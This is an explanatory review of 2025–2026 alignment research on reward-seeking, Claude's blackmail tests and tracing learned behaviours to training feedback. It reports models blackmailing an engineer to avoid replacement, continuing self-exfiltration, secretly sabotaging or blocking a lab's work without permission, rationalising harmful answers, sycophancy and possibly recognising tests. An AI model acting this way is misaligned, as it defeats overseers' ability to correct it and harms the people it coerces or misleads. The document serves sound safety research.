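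A model that stops cheating may have learned to do tasks properly, or it may have learned that its graders now reward honesty. Either kind of model would do well on a test it believes is graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues), published in July 2026 by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a way to distinguish them. The paper describes a model as reward-seeking if it bases its behaviour on what it believes a grader rewards.

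Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model that always skips difficult tests may do so from habit, without reasoning about rewards. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes that graders reward good behaviour. In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

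*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) measures reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs are changed. The researchers changed these beliefs by fine-tuning the model on invented news articles, academic papers and textbooks written as though some claim were true. They used this method because hints in a prompt are an unreliable test, since models can be suspicious of them.

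Teaching a model one belief isn't enough to show why its behaviour changes. Suppose the documents say that graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, and the model starts using more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have concluded that users prefer them, or just have them in mind after reading about them so often.

The contrast helps to rule out these other explanations. The researchers fine-tune two copies of the model. One learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions and the user prefers ordinary loops, while the other learns the reverse. They then calculate:

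grader gap = (rate when the grader prefers comprehensions) − (rate when the user prefers them)

Each rate is how often that copy uses comprehensions instead of ordinary loops. If the copies use them 80 and 30 per cent of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points towards the grader's preference. A model that uses them 80 per cent of the time regardless of what the grader or user prefers has a gap of zero, and one that follows the user has a negative gap. Both copies read about both styles, so greater familiarity with comprehensions should largely cancel out.

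Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They set the grader against the user, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. Across three neutral choices of coding style, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from the early to the late versions. The gaps between the other authorities stayed small and changed less, so the later model had become more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

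The same change appeared in tests of honesty. The researchers taught one copy that graders reward finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and taught the other the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete its task. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified a report. The early version behaved similarly whichever belief it held, but the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought graders reward.

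The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. They trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom each copy favoured. A version of the same model that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards had a gap of 86 points on list comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Because even the unmodified model had a sizeable gap, one model's gap is hard to interpret without a comparison.

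The o3 results come from one run without safety training, so they don't describe the model that OpenAI released. Fine-tuning on invented documents also changes the model under test, and the method works only to the extent that the documents change the model's beliefs. A large gap also doesn't explain why a model follows the grader. The model may value approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining.

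Safety training could produce the same ambiguity. The LessWrong post *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* warns that alignment training may change what a reward-seeking model believes about graders without changing its values. Developers could check for this by running the contrastive test before and after a repair. If cheating falls but the model still follows whatever it believes the grader wants, it may start cheating again when it expects a different grader or no grader.

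## Blackmail in tests of Claude: a gap in the feedback and how it was closed

In 2025 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4, in tests before its release, often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. This probably happened because training had hardly covered that kind of situation, not because a faulty training environment had rewarded the behaviour.

### The test

The scenario made the model an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The system prompt told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Anthropic reports in the system card for Opus 4 that the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of rollouts, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values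 and was more capable.

Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ways of arguing for its survival, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic had designed the scenario to rule these out, leaving only blackmail or acceptance.

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of 16 models from several companies. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. The rate was 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers said they had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", whereas real work usually offers other options. The 96 per cent figure therefore does not estimate how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

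The models could identify their actions as blackmail. In a typical piece of reasoning, a model with the goal of serving American interests wrote that using the affair could be considered blackmail, but that being decommissioned would permanently end its ability to pursue that goal.

### Wrong rewards or missing training?

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, sets out two possible explanations for the blackmail. Rewards used after pretraining might have encouraged it by accident, or it might have come from pretraining and later training had failed to discourage it. A longer account for researchers, also titled *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), divides the first explanation in two. The rewards for being helpful, honest and harmless could have been at fault, or training for skills such as coding could have generalised badly.

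Anthropic now believes that a gap in training was largely responsible for the blackmail. When it trained the Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its alignment data was ordinary RLHF on chats, with no use of tools. That had been enough for a chatbot, but in the blackmail test the model acted as an agent that could read and send emails.

Reward-based training optimises the average reward across the training prompts, so it does not directly shape the model's behaviour in situations that never occur in them. That behaviour depends on what the model learned from other tasks and what remains from pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it by acting as AI characters in science fiction often do.

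Several experiments support this. In one, Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its later training, focused on alignment data, on a smaller model. The rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and levelled off early. If the alignment rewards had been encouraging blackmail, that rate should have risen.

In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that the good behaviour learned in safety training depended partly on the model playing the Claude character. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model (one that had only been pretrained) on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs. Misbehaviour fell significantly, although the stories were not about blackmail.

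Adding tool descriptions to chat-based safety environments also made the model improve faster on the tests. The users' requests stayed the same and the tools were never needed, so just making the training look more like agent work helped a little.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is mixed. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs cut the models' misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

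OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests the same idea on a model the size of its o4-mini. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. One version of the model was midtrained on about 340 million tokens about AIs choosing well, another on the same amount about AIs choosing badly, and a third on neither. All three were then trained on maths, coding and reasoning, without any safety training. In a blackmail test, the version trained on good AIs behaved better than the one trained on bad AIs, but both behaved better than the version trained on neither. If the model simply copied the AI characters in its training text, training on bad ones should have made it behave worse than that third version. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of the subject may make misbehaviour more salient to a model, and so make good behaviour easier to learn.

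The evidence that the feedback had a gap is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that the blackmail came from science fiction is weaker. Anthropic has also not ruled out that skills training contributed. The scaled-down run focused on alignment data, and stories about good AIs could reduce blackmail whatever its cause. Kutasov and colleagues say they normally test a suspect environment by training with and without it, but they report no such comparison for Claude 4's skills training. High blackmail rates in other companies' models make a single faulty reward at Anthropic an unlikely explanation, but these companies may have shared gaps in their safety training as well as similar pretraining text.

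### Teaching the action and teaching the reason

Anthropic first tried training on scenarios much like the test. It had Claude generate tens of thousands of "honeypots", in which an AI has a strong goal and a tempting but unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. An AI judge selected about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted, and Anthropic then trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate them. The model's average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent across three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

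This may have achieved so little because the transcripts came from the model itself and mostly showed it what it already did. If it resisted 78 per cent of the training honeypots, the same share as in the tests, learning that a transcript passed the filter provided only about 0.36 bits of information (−log₂ 0.78). By this rough calculation, that comes to less than half a kilobyte of new information over 10,000 transcripts, which contained 30 million tokens of text.

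Selecting transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this model, like Claude, was poor at judging which behaviour was appropriate in such situations.

The researchers then added instructions to the system prompt used to generate the responses, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training so that the model would learn to respond that way without being told. In one response generated without the instructions, an AI that assessed damaged boats wrote mostly about a rival system's failings, then rejected sabotage in one sentence. In one generated with them, an AI that could have falsified performance data first considered its obligations, then decided to do its assigned work and object openly. Both AIs behaved well, but training on responses generated with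 the instructions cut misbehaviour to about 3 per cent. A larger set of about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1 per cent.

The reasoning in these examples was the explanation shown to the user. Anthropic had turned off the model's separate chain of thought, so the method did not train the model to make its private reasoning look acceptable.

### Advice for people with dilemmas

Anthropic's most efficient dataset put the user, rather than the AI, in a difficult position. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and asked Claude for advice. In one example, the head of cybersecurity for a power grid asked how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude declined to choose a threshold, asked why an earlier automated response had cut off 47,000 customers, and suggested ways to speed up approval.

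People wrote the constitution and designed the process. Claude wrote the requests and drafted the answers, then compared each answer with the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote it. The trained model misbehaved in 19 per cent of runs without this final rewriting, and in about 1 per cent with it. Training on answers that merely discussed ethical dilemmas was evidently not enough, and the quality of the answers accounted for most of the improvement.

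This dataset contained only 3 million tokens. Anthropic calls it 28 times more efficient, which fits a comparison with the 85-million-token honeypot set. The new dataset was about a tenth the size of the one that produced the 3 per cent result, which had roughly 30 million tokens.

The model trained on advice also scored best overall for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a much wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the danger of training too close to a test. After Anthropic trained it on the synthetic honeypots, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

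### Documents about principles, and a different baseline

Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the constitution before teaching the model to chat. They trained a base model on AI-written blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discussed the constitution, and on stories about AIs acting on similar principles. Some stories showed characters setting boundaries or handling self-criticism, and narrated the characters' thoughts. They then taught the model to chat using a small, general set of transcripts. Its blackmail rate was 19 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a model trained without the documents and stories.

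This result looks worse than 3 per cent, but the experiments measured different things:

| Training | Starting model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered good behaviour | Claude Sonnet 4 | Average of three | 22% | 15% |
| Good behaviour with reasons | Claude Sonnet 4 | Average of three | 22% | 3% |
| Advice on dilemmas | Claude Sonnet 4 | Average of three | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents and stories | Base model | Blackmail only | 65% | 19% |

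The two results are not directly comparable, because Claude Sonnet 4 had already been through Anthropic's full training, including its safety training, and the base model had not. The base model's figure also covers only blackmail. Neither starting rate can be compared with the 96 per cent for Opus 4, a different model in the original study, so it would be wrong to say that Anthropic reduced blackmail from 96 to 3 per cent. The lower final figure for advice does not show that advice works better than documents. Comparing percentage reductions would not solve the problem, because Sonnet 4's earlier training may already have removed the failures that were easiest to fix.

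A better comparison tests the methods on the same starting model, as Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did with two open Qwen models in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained the models on documents about principles and on conversations that demonstrated those principles. Together, these cut misbehaviour in tests like the blackmail one from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in the other. Neither worked nearly as well alone. However, one model reached almost zero without the documents when it was trained on far more demonstrations that included reasoning, so part of the documents' benefit may be that developers need fewer demonstrations.

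### Whether the improvement lasts

Anthropic checked whether further reinforcement learning would undo the improvements. It prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had learned from documents about the constitution, and trained them all in environments that reward harmless behaviour. The versions that behaved better before this training still behaved better after it.

This was an easy test of durability, because the later rewards also favoured good behaviour. In OpenAI's experiment, the later rewards were only for reasoning tasks, and most of the differences produced by the documents disappeared except in tests that closely resembled the documents.

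Training that conflicts with the principles can do more damage. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest choice agreed. When the two later disagreed, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured profit over the charter cut that figure to 13 per cent. The model still discussed and endorsed the charter about as readily in conversation, so asking about its principles would not have revealed the change. The setting was simple and most conditions had only one training run, but the effect appeared in models of several sizes.

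Explaining the reasons for a model's rules may not prevent it from learning to break them when it is rewarded for doing so. Li and colleagues had found that models were less likely to reinterpret their rules to excuse harmful actions when the training documents explained the values behind them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a constitution, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests written as maths problems. It learned to do this more slowly than the original model but ended up answering nearly as often, and giving reasons for the rules made little difference. Its reasoning usually included an argument that the rules did not apply, in one case because a makeshift knife was "just a small weapon".

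Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it. They say that developers also need to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

### How missing coverage differs from a wrong reward

A wrong reward leaves evidence in the training records, because the unwanted behaviour appears in rollouts, scores well and becomes more common. Investigators can then compare scores, as OpenAI did for the goblins. If training never covered a situation, there are no relevant rollouts, so investigators have to imagine the situation and build a test for it.

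Wrong rewards and missing coverage also need different repairs. Developers can correct or remove a wrong reward and roll the model back to a version from before the reward took effect. A rollback doesn't fix missing coverage, because the earlier version has the same gap, so developers have to add examples or environments. If they add good examples but leave a wrong reward in place, the model can learn the behaviour again.

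The Opus 4 system card describes two other apparent gaps. Once the model believed it had begun copying itself off Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic found that its ordinary training did not substantially penalise this, and added targeted training only at a late stage. Early versions also readily obeyed harmful system prompts. Anthropic largely fixed that with several changes, including restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out.

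Baines and colleagues distinguish data that leaves out a situation from data that covers it but fits more than one motive. The 10,000 filtered transcripts may have had the second problem. They showed an AI resisting temptation in scenarios close to the test, but many barely indicated why, so a model could imitate them without learning a reason that applied elsewhere.

### What a perfect score leaves open

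Anthropic says that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has resorted to blackmail in the original test. For Haiku 4.5, this is weak evidence that the problem was fixed more widely, because Anthropic had trained it, like Sonnet 4.5, on very similar scenarios. Anthropic did not train later models on such scenarios, but the blackmail test was widely reported, and the training data of models pretrained after June 2025 may include those reports.

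Claude may also recognise the test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method in which one copy of a model describes the model's internal activity in words and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. In runs where Claude refused to blackmail and expressed no suspicion, the descriptions still included remarks about a constructed scenario meant to manipulate it. The descriptions sometimes include made-up details, so Anthropic looks for repeated themes and tries to confirm them in other ways. If the descriptions are right, some refusals show only how Claude behaves when it suspects a test.

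Testing models in new scenarios is more informative than repeating the old one. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the original study, placed each model as an agent in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to remove another model's capacity for introspection, despite the agent's earlier objections. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. No Claude model sabotaged it secretly, but Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team in 13 of 20 runs. Opus 4.7 did this in two.

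These rates are not a sound basis for ranking the models, since the researchers were searching for failures and had developed the scenario using only some of the models. Twenty runs can also miss a fairly common behaviour. A model that secretly sabotaged the work 10 per cent of the time would have about a 12 per cent chance of never doing so in 20 runs.

In May 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its auditing was "not yet sufficient to rule out" situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. Anthropic blamed that summer's break-ins during cybersecurity tests on poor operational security, but also on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The model that defended blackmail as a way to keep serving American interests had reasoned similarly.

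## Tracing a behaviour to the feedback that taught it

Anthropic had few training records relevant to Claude's blackmail, because training had hardly covered such situations. Even when the records contain the cause of a behaviour, investigators have to find it among hundreds of thousands of comparisons or millions of rollouts. Researchers call this task data attribution.

Developers can more easily trace a behaviour to the feedback that taught it when they train on a stored set of comparisons, because the set stays the same however often they use it. In reinforcement learning, the model generates new rollouts throughout training, and each update changes what it generates next.

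### Reading a set of human comparisons

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) present a way to find out what a set of comparisons rewards without guessing in advance. They applied it to seven public datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems.

The method starts by converting two answers into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracting one list from the other. If both answers give the same recipe, one in bullet points and the other in prose, the recipe largely cancels out and the difference mostly reflects the layout.

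People can't read these numbers directly, so the researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each difference from a limited set of features. Theirs has 32 features and uses about four for each pair. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match its actual values well enough.

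Finally, a regression estimates how each feature relates to people's choices:

P(A chosen) = σ(a + b·z + c·ℓ)

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, z measures how much more of the feature A has than B, and ℓ is the difference in word count. The regression fits a, b and c to the recorded choices. If b is −0.5, one more standard deviation of the feature cuts the odds of choosing A by about 39 per cent. Including ℓ prevents the effect of length from being attributed to a feature that is common in long answers.

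In predicting annotators' choices, the readable features achieved about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance. Some annotators had written reasons for their choices, which the method never used. At least one of a pair's active features matched the stated reason 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for inactive features picked at random.

### Votes against refusals

The strongest preference on LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, was against refusals, which lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points after accounting for length. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often contained unsafe content. Crowdworkers' comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset show the opposite preference. Going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's win rate by 14 percentage points.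 Developers often mix such datasets, so a model may receive contradictory feedback.

Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choices in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model with 3 billion weights. They tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25 per cent. Accuracy was 8.9 per cent with the original choices and 46.2 per cent with the reversed ones, while accuracy on other topics did not change significantly.

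The paper reports this as a "+37%" safety gain. The figure measures how often a reward model prefers the right answer, not how safely a chatbot behaves after training with that reward model. The relabelled version was still wrong more than half the time.

Many users may really have preferred the unsafe answers. By relabelling, the researchers overruled those users rather than correcting mistakes in the usual sense. Developers who find a preference through an audit still have to decide whether to keep it.

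Interpreting a feature also requires reading the examples behind it. In another dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so they were unlikely to be hostile to environmentalism. In the examples, sustainability seemed irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on this data could still learn to penalise the subject even where it is relevant.

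The method is poor at detecting factual errors, because embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct. For example, it would probably not reveal that labellers had accepted faulty code.

Developers can also choose which comparisons to reread by looking for those where AI models disagree with the human label. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined a reward model trained on HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs. In 26 per cent of pairs, the trained model still scored the answer people had rejected higher. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same pairs independently. It agreed with the human choice in 86 per cent of the pairs where the reward model's preference matched that choice both before and after training, but in only 34 per cent of those where it didn't match either time. Some of the human labels in this second group are probably mistaken or ambiguous, but AI models often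 share errors, so developers shouldn't assume that the people were wrong.

An audit can also use a reward model's internal activity. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find safety-related features in this activity, then ranked comparisons by those features. Discarding the lowest-ranked comparisons improved the reward model's score on safety tests.

### What a gradient can reveal

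These audits describe the preferences in a dataset but don't establish which examples taught a model a particular behaviour. Gradient-based attribution is meant to identify those examples by estimating how each training example changed the weights.

During training, software computes a number called the loss, which measures the model's error on an example. The gradient has one entry for each weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A training step moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient to reduce the loss.

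To explain flattery, for instance, investigators calculate another gradient, for the loss on a flattering reply. They then take the inner product of the two gradients, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a model has only three weights, the training example's gradient is (2, −1, 0) and the flattering reply's is (1, 1, 3). The inner product is:

(2 × 1) + (−1 × 1) + (0 × 3) = 1

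The inner product is positive, so a small training step on the example also lowers the loss on the flattering reply and makes flattery more likely. An example with the gradient (−1, 0, −1) would give an inner product of −4, so training on it would make flattery less likely.

The weights change throughout training, so investigators repeat the calculation with several saved versions of the model. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, give the formula for a widely used method called TracIn:

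score = Σ η · (g_example · g_behaviour)

The sum runs over the saved versions, g stands for a gradient and η is the size of the training step at each version. An inner product depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as their directions, so doubling every entry in an example's gradient doubles its score. Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both gradients gives the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction.

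This kind of attribution can find planted errors in human data. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), researchers reversed some HH-RLHF labels to favour long or sycophantic answers. A gradient-based method identified the altered comparisons better than all the alternatives they tried.

Calculating and comparing gradients with billions of entries takes a lot of compute, and the results are noisy. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes using the model's internal activity instead. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that simple methods of this kind approximate a more elaborate form of attribution and can perform comparably while running 20 times faster.

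### A harmful habit with a findable cause

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri traced a behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. The open model OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, but after direct preference optimisation it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction. It refused every time it was asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95 per cent of the time when the request added "no more than 50 words".

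Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts on which the model's behaviour had changed in this way. For each prompt, they fed the old refusal and the new harmful answer into the earlier version of the model, recorded its average internal activity for each answer, and subtracted one from the other. They then averaged these differences to get a "probe", a direction in the model's internal activity that represents the change in behaviour.

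The researchers then calculated the same kind of difference for each of the 378,000 training pairs, subtracting the rejected answer's activity from the preferred answer's. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected answer refused.

A high rank is only a hypothesis, so they changed the data and repeated the preference training:

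| Change to the data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four source models | 84% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs, about 8 per cent of the data, did not noticeably harm maths or instruction following, though the model refused slightly too often. Swapping the labels slightly lowered its maths score. At this scale, the probe worked better than a gradient-based method or an AI judge that rated toxicity, but both did better when Xiao and Aranguri removed the fewest pairs. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge.

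This audit examined stored comparisons in which GPT-4o, rather than people, had graded answers written by twenty AI models. The third repair was possible because the records showed which model had written each answer.

### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

The same approach failed on sycophancy in a later OLMo model. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions that it answered correctly, then had a simulated user dispute its answers. The model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time before preference training and 32 per cent of the time afterwards.

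The researchers looked for examples that could have taught this behaviour and found none. Only 4 per cent of the roughly 260,000 training pairs contained more than one turn of conversation. The user corrected a fact in just 11 of these, and none of those showed the model giving in wrongly. When only one of the two answers in a pair accepted a user's false premise, that answer was preferred just 10.6 per cent of the time. Anyone rereading the data would have concluded that it discouraged sycophancy.

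The cause was which models had written the answers. For nearly half of the pairs, developers had used the answer from Qwen3-32B, a large model, as the preferred one and the answer from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected one. The large model usually writes better answers, but on this test it was also 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Direct preference optimisation trains a model to become more like the source of the preferred answers and less like the source of the rejected ones, so it can pass on differences between the two models that no reader would notice in a single pair.

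Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 models on answers from different pairs of source models. They used the following quantity to predict how sycophantic each trained model would be:

ln(s_C / s_R)

Here s_C is the sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the preferred answers, and s_R is that of the model that wrote the rejected ones. The quantity is zero when the rates are equal and about 3.1 for the two Qwen models. It accounted for 76 per cent of the variation between the trained models. Training only on the pairs from the two Qwen models produced a sycophancy rate of 35 per cent, and reversing the labels on those pairs reduced it to 0.6 per cent. Reversing the labels is a good way to test the cause, but it is a poor repair because it also teaches the model to prefer the weaker model's answers.

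The researchers ranked the data with Xiao and Aranguri's probe method, but removing up to 60,000 suspect pairs did not reduce sycophancy. Removing half that number had cut harmful compliance by 63 per cent. They also found that 75,000 randomly chosen pairs from the two Qwen models were enough to produce the full effect, which suggests that developers could discard over 70 per cent of the dataset and still get an equally sycophantic model. When so many pairs each contribute a little, even a perfect ranking cannot identify a small group that causes the behaviour.

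Changing where the answers come from looks more promising. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing preferred and rejected answers from models with similar levels of sycophancy, which could be done by having an AI judge choose from a large pool of models. Training only on the pairs that OLMo 3's developers had made that way caused less than half of the rise in sycophancy. The experiments covered models with 7 to 8 billion weights and one kind of sycophancy, so larger models may also acquire it in other ways.

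As in the OLMo 2 case, no people made these comparisons. The two cases therefore show that a behaviour learned from stored AI feedback can have a concentrated or a diffuse cause, but they don't show which is more common in human feedback. If the slight preference for AI-sounding words that Juzek and Ward measured is real, it would be a diffuse cause.

### When the model writes its own training data

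Tracing is harder in reinforcement learning because rollouts affect later rollouts. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) deals with this by considering one round of training at a time and estimating how the records collected in that round affected the next update.

Attribution within a single training round can miss much of a rollout's effect. If an early rollout mentions a goblin and earns a high reward, the model becomes slightly more likely to mention goblins in the next round. Those mentions earn rewards too, and the habit grows. *RL-IF* (2026) distinguishes a training sample's immediate influence from its long-term influence. It finds that single-round attribution gives biased estimates of long-term influence and tends to overrate samples from late in an episode.

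Gradients can still be useful during reinforcement learning. Before each update, Shu and colleagues discarded rollouts whose gradients pointed away from those of examples of good reasoning. Across models with 1 to 8 billion weights, the filtering beat standard training by a statistically significant margin in 36 of 45 tests, and it worked better than discarding half the rollouts at random. But a filter can improve training by being right on average, so these results don't show that gradients can reliably identify which individual rollouts taught a behaviour.

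### A planted behaviour and three runs

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution methods on a behaviour with a known cause. A model with 1.5 billion weights learned to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". It first learned the association from ten examples, then went through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with group-relative updates. During the first 200 steps, a randomly chosen half of the rollouts could earn a large bonus for containing "QZXBT". A successful attribution method should identify the rollouts that received the bonus.

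In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing those rollouts and retraining had reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points. Removing the same number of random rollouts had made no difference, so the behaviour came at least partly from those specific rollouts.

Nautiyal ran the main experiment three times with identical settings but different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. The attribution methods first ranked whole training steps. The table gives the share of top-ranked rollouts that had received the bonus:

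| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the behaviour | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Expected by chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

The targeted methods look less impressive when compared with gradient size, which contains no information about "QZXBT". This is because group-relative updates change the weights only if the rewards within a group of attempts differ. The bonus made rewards differ more often, so steps with bonuses tended to have larger gradients, whatever the model was learning.

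On the early steps that changed the weights, every method scored within about three points of chance. They could hardly have done better, because all the rollouts in a step shared one gradient.

Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each rollout. The training logs did not include the rollouts' text, so Nautiyal generated new ones with the model from step 100. By that step, 82 to 93 per cent of rollouts contained "QZXBT", and one without it was unusual for the model. The probability the model assigned to a rollout therefore predicted whether it contained the word at least as well as the gradient methods did.

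After adjusting for this, Nautiyal measured how often each method ranked a rollout with the word above one without it. Chance would give 50 per cent:

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 48.6% | 62.4% | 62.9% |
| Gradient size | 72.6% | 52.4% | 73.7% |

Only size appeared to work in the first run, only direction in the second, and both in the third. The results were unstable even within a run. When the model from the second run generated a new batch of rollouts, the figure for direction fell from 62.4 to 52.6 per cent.

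One signal did appear in all three runs. Nautiyal calculated the gradient for the "QZXBT" tokens alone and compared it with a target gradient taken from places where the word occurred in the model's real responses. The cosine similarities were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. When the target came from artificially putting the word at the start of a reply, the similarities were close to zero or negative. A few tokens have little effect on the gradient of a long response, so attributing behaviour to particular passages may work better than attributing it to whole rollouts.

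This is a small study by one author, with one planted word and one training algorithm. "QZXBT" is much easier to find than sycophancy, since a text search combined with the reward records would have identified nearly all the boosted rollouts. The token-level signal may not carry over to behaviour that is spread across a response. The results are a good reason to distrust an attribution result from a single run that nobody has compared with gradient size, but they don't prove that attribution fails in larger systems.

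### Is human feedback easier to audit?

Movva and colleagues found an unsafe preference in LMArena's data and changed it by reversing 1,000 labels, while Nautiyal could not reliably identify the rollouts behind a planted word. These results don't establish that human feedback is easier to audit than automated optimisation, because the studies also differ in whether the data was fixed. The stored comparisons in both OLMo cases were as easy to reread as LMArena's, although AI models had produced them. Human feedback can also be hard to revisit. When a programmer rejects an edit from Cursor's current model, Cursor can store the rejection but usually can't ask the programmer to judge the edit again.

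If developers store the comparisons, they can test a diagnosis by changing the data, retraining and checking whether the behaviour disappears. But they may not find a small set of comparisons to change. For example, they could reread all of OLMo 3's preference data without discovering why the model gives in to users.

With an automated reward, developers can change one feature of an answer and score it again. To find out whether a reward favours needless caveats, for example, they could add one to each of a thousand answers and measure the average change in reward. They don't need to know which rollout taught the model to add caveats. OpenAI identified its Nerdy reward in a similar way, by comparing the scores of rollouts with and without creature words, and could then remove it.

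This test also works on part of RLHF, because developers can use a reward model trained on human comparisons to score as many new answers as they like. If the scores show a suspicious preference, developers can search the stored comparisons for its source. Asking the original labellers to judge thousands of altered answers would cost far more, and their standards might have changed.

Rescoring can show what earns a high reward, but not how a model will generalise from that reward. In OLMo 3's case, scoring answers for agreement would have misled investigators, because the preferred answers were no more agreeable than the rejected ones. They found the cause only by comparing the models that had written the answers.

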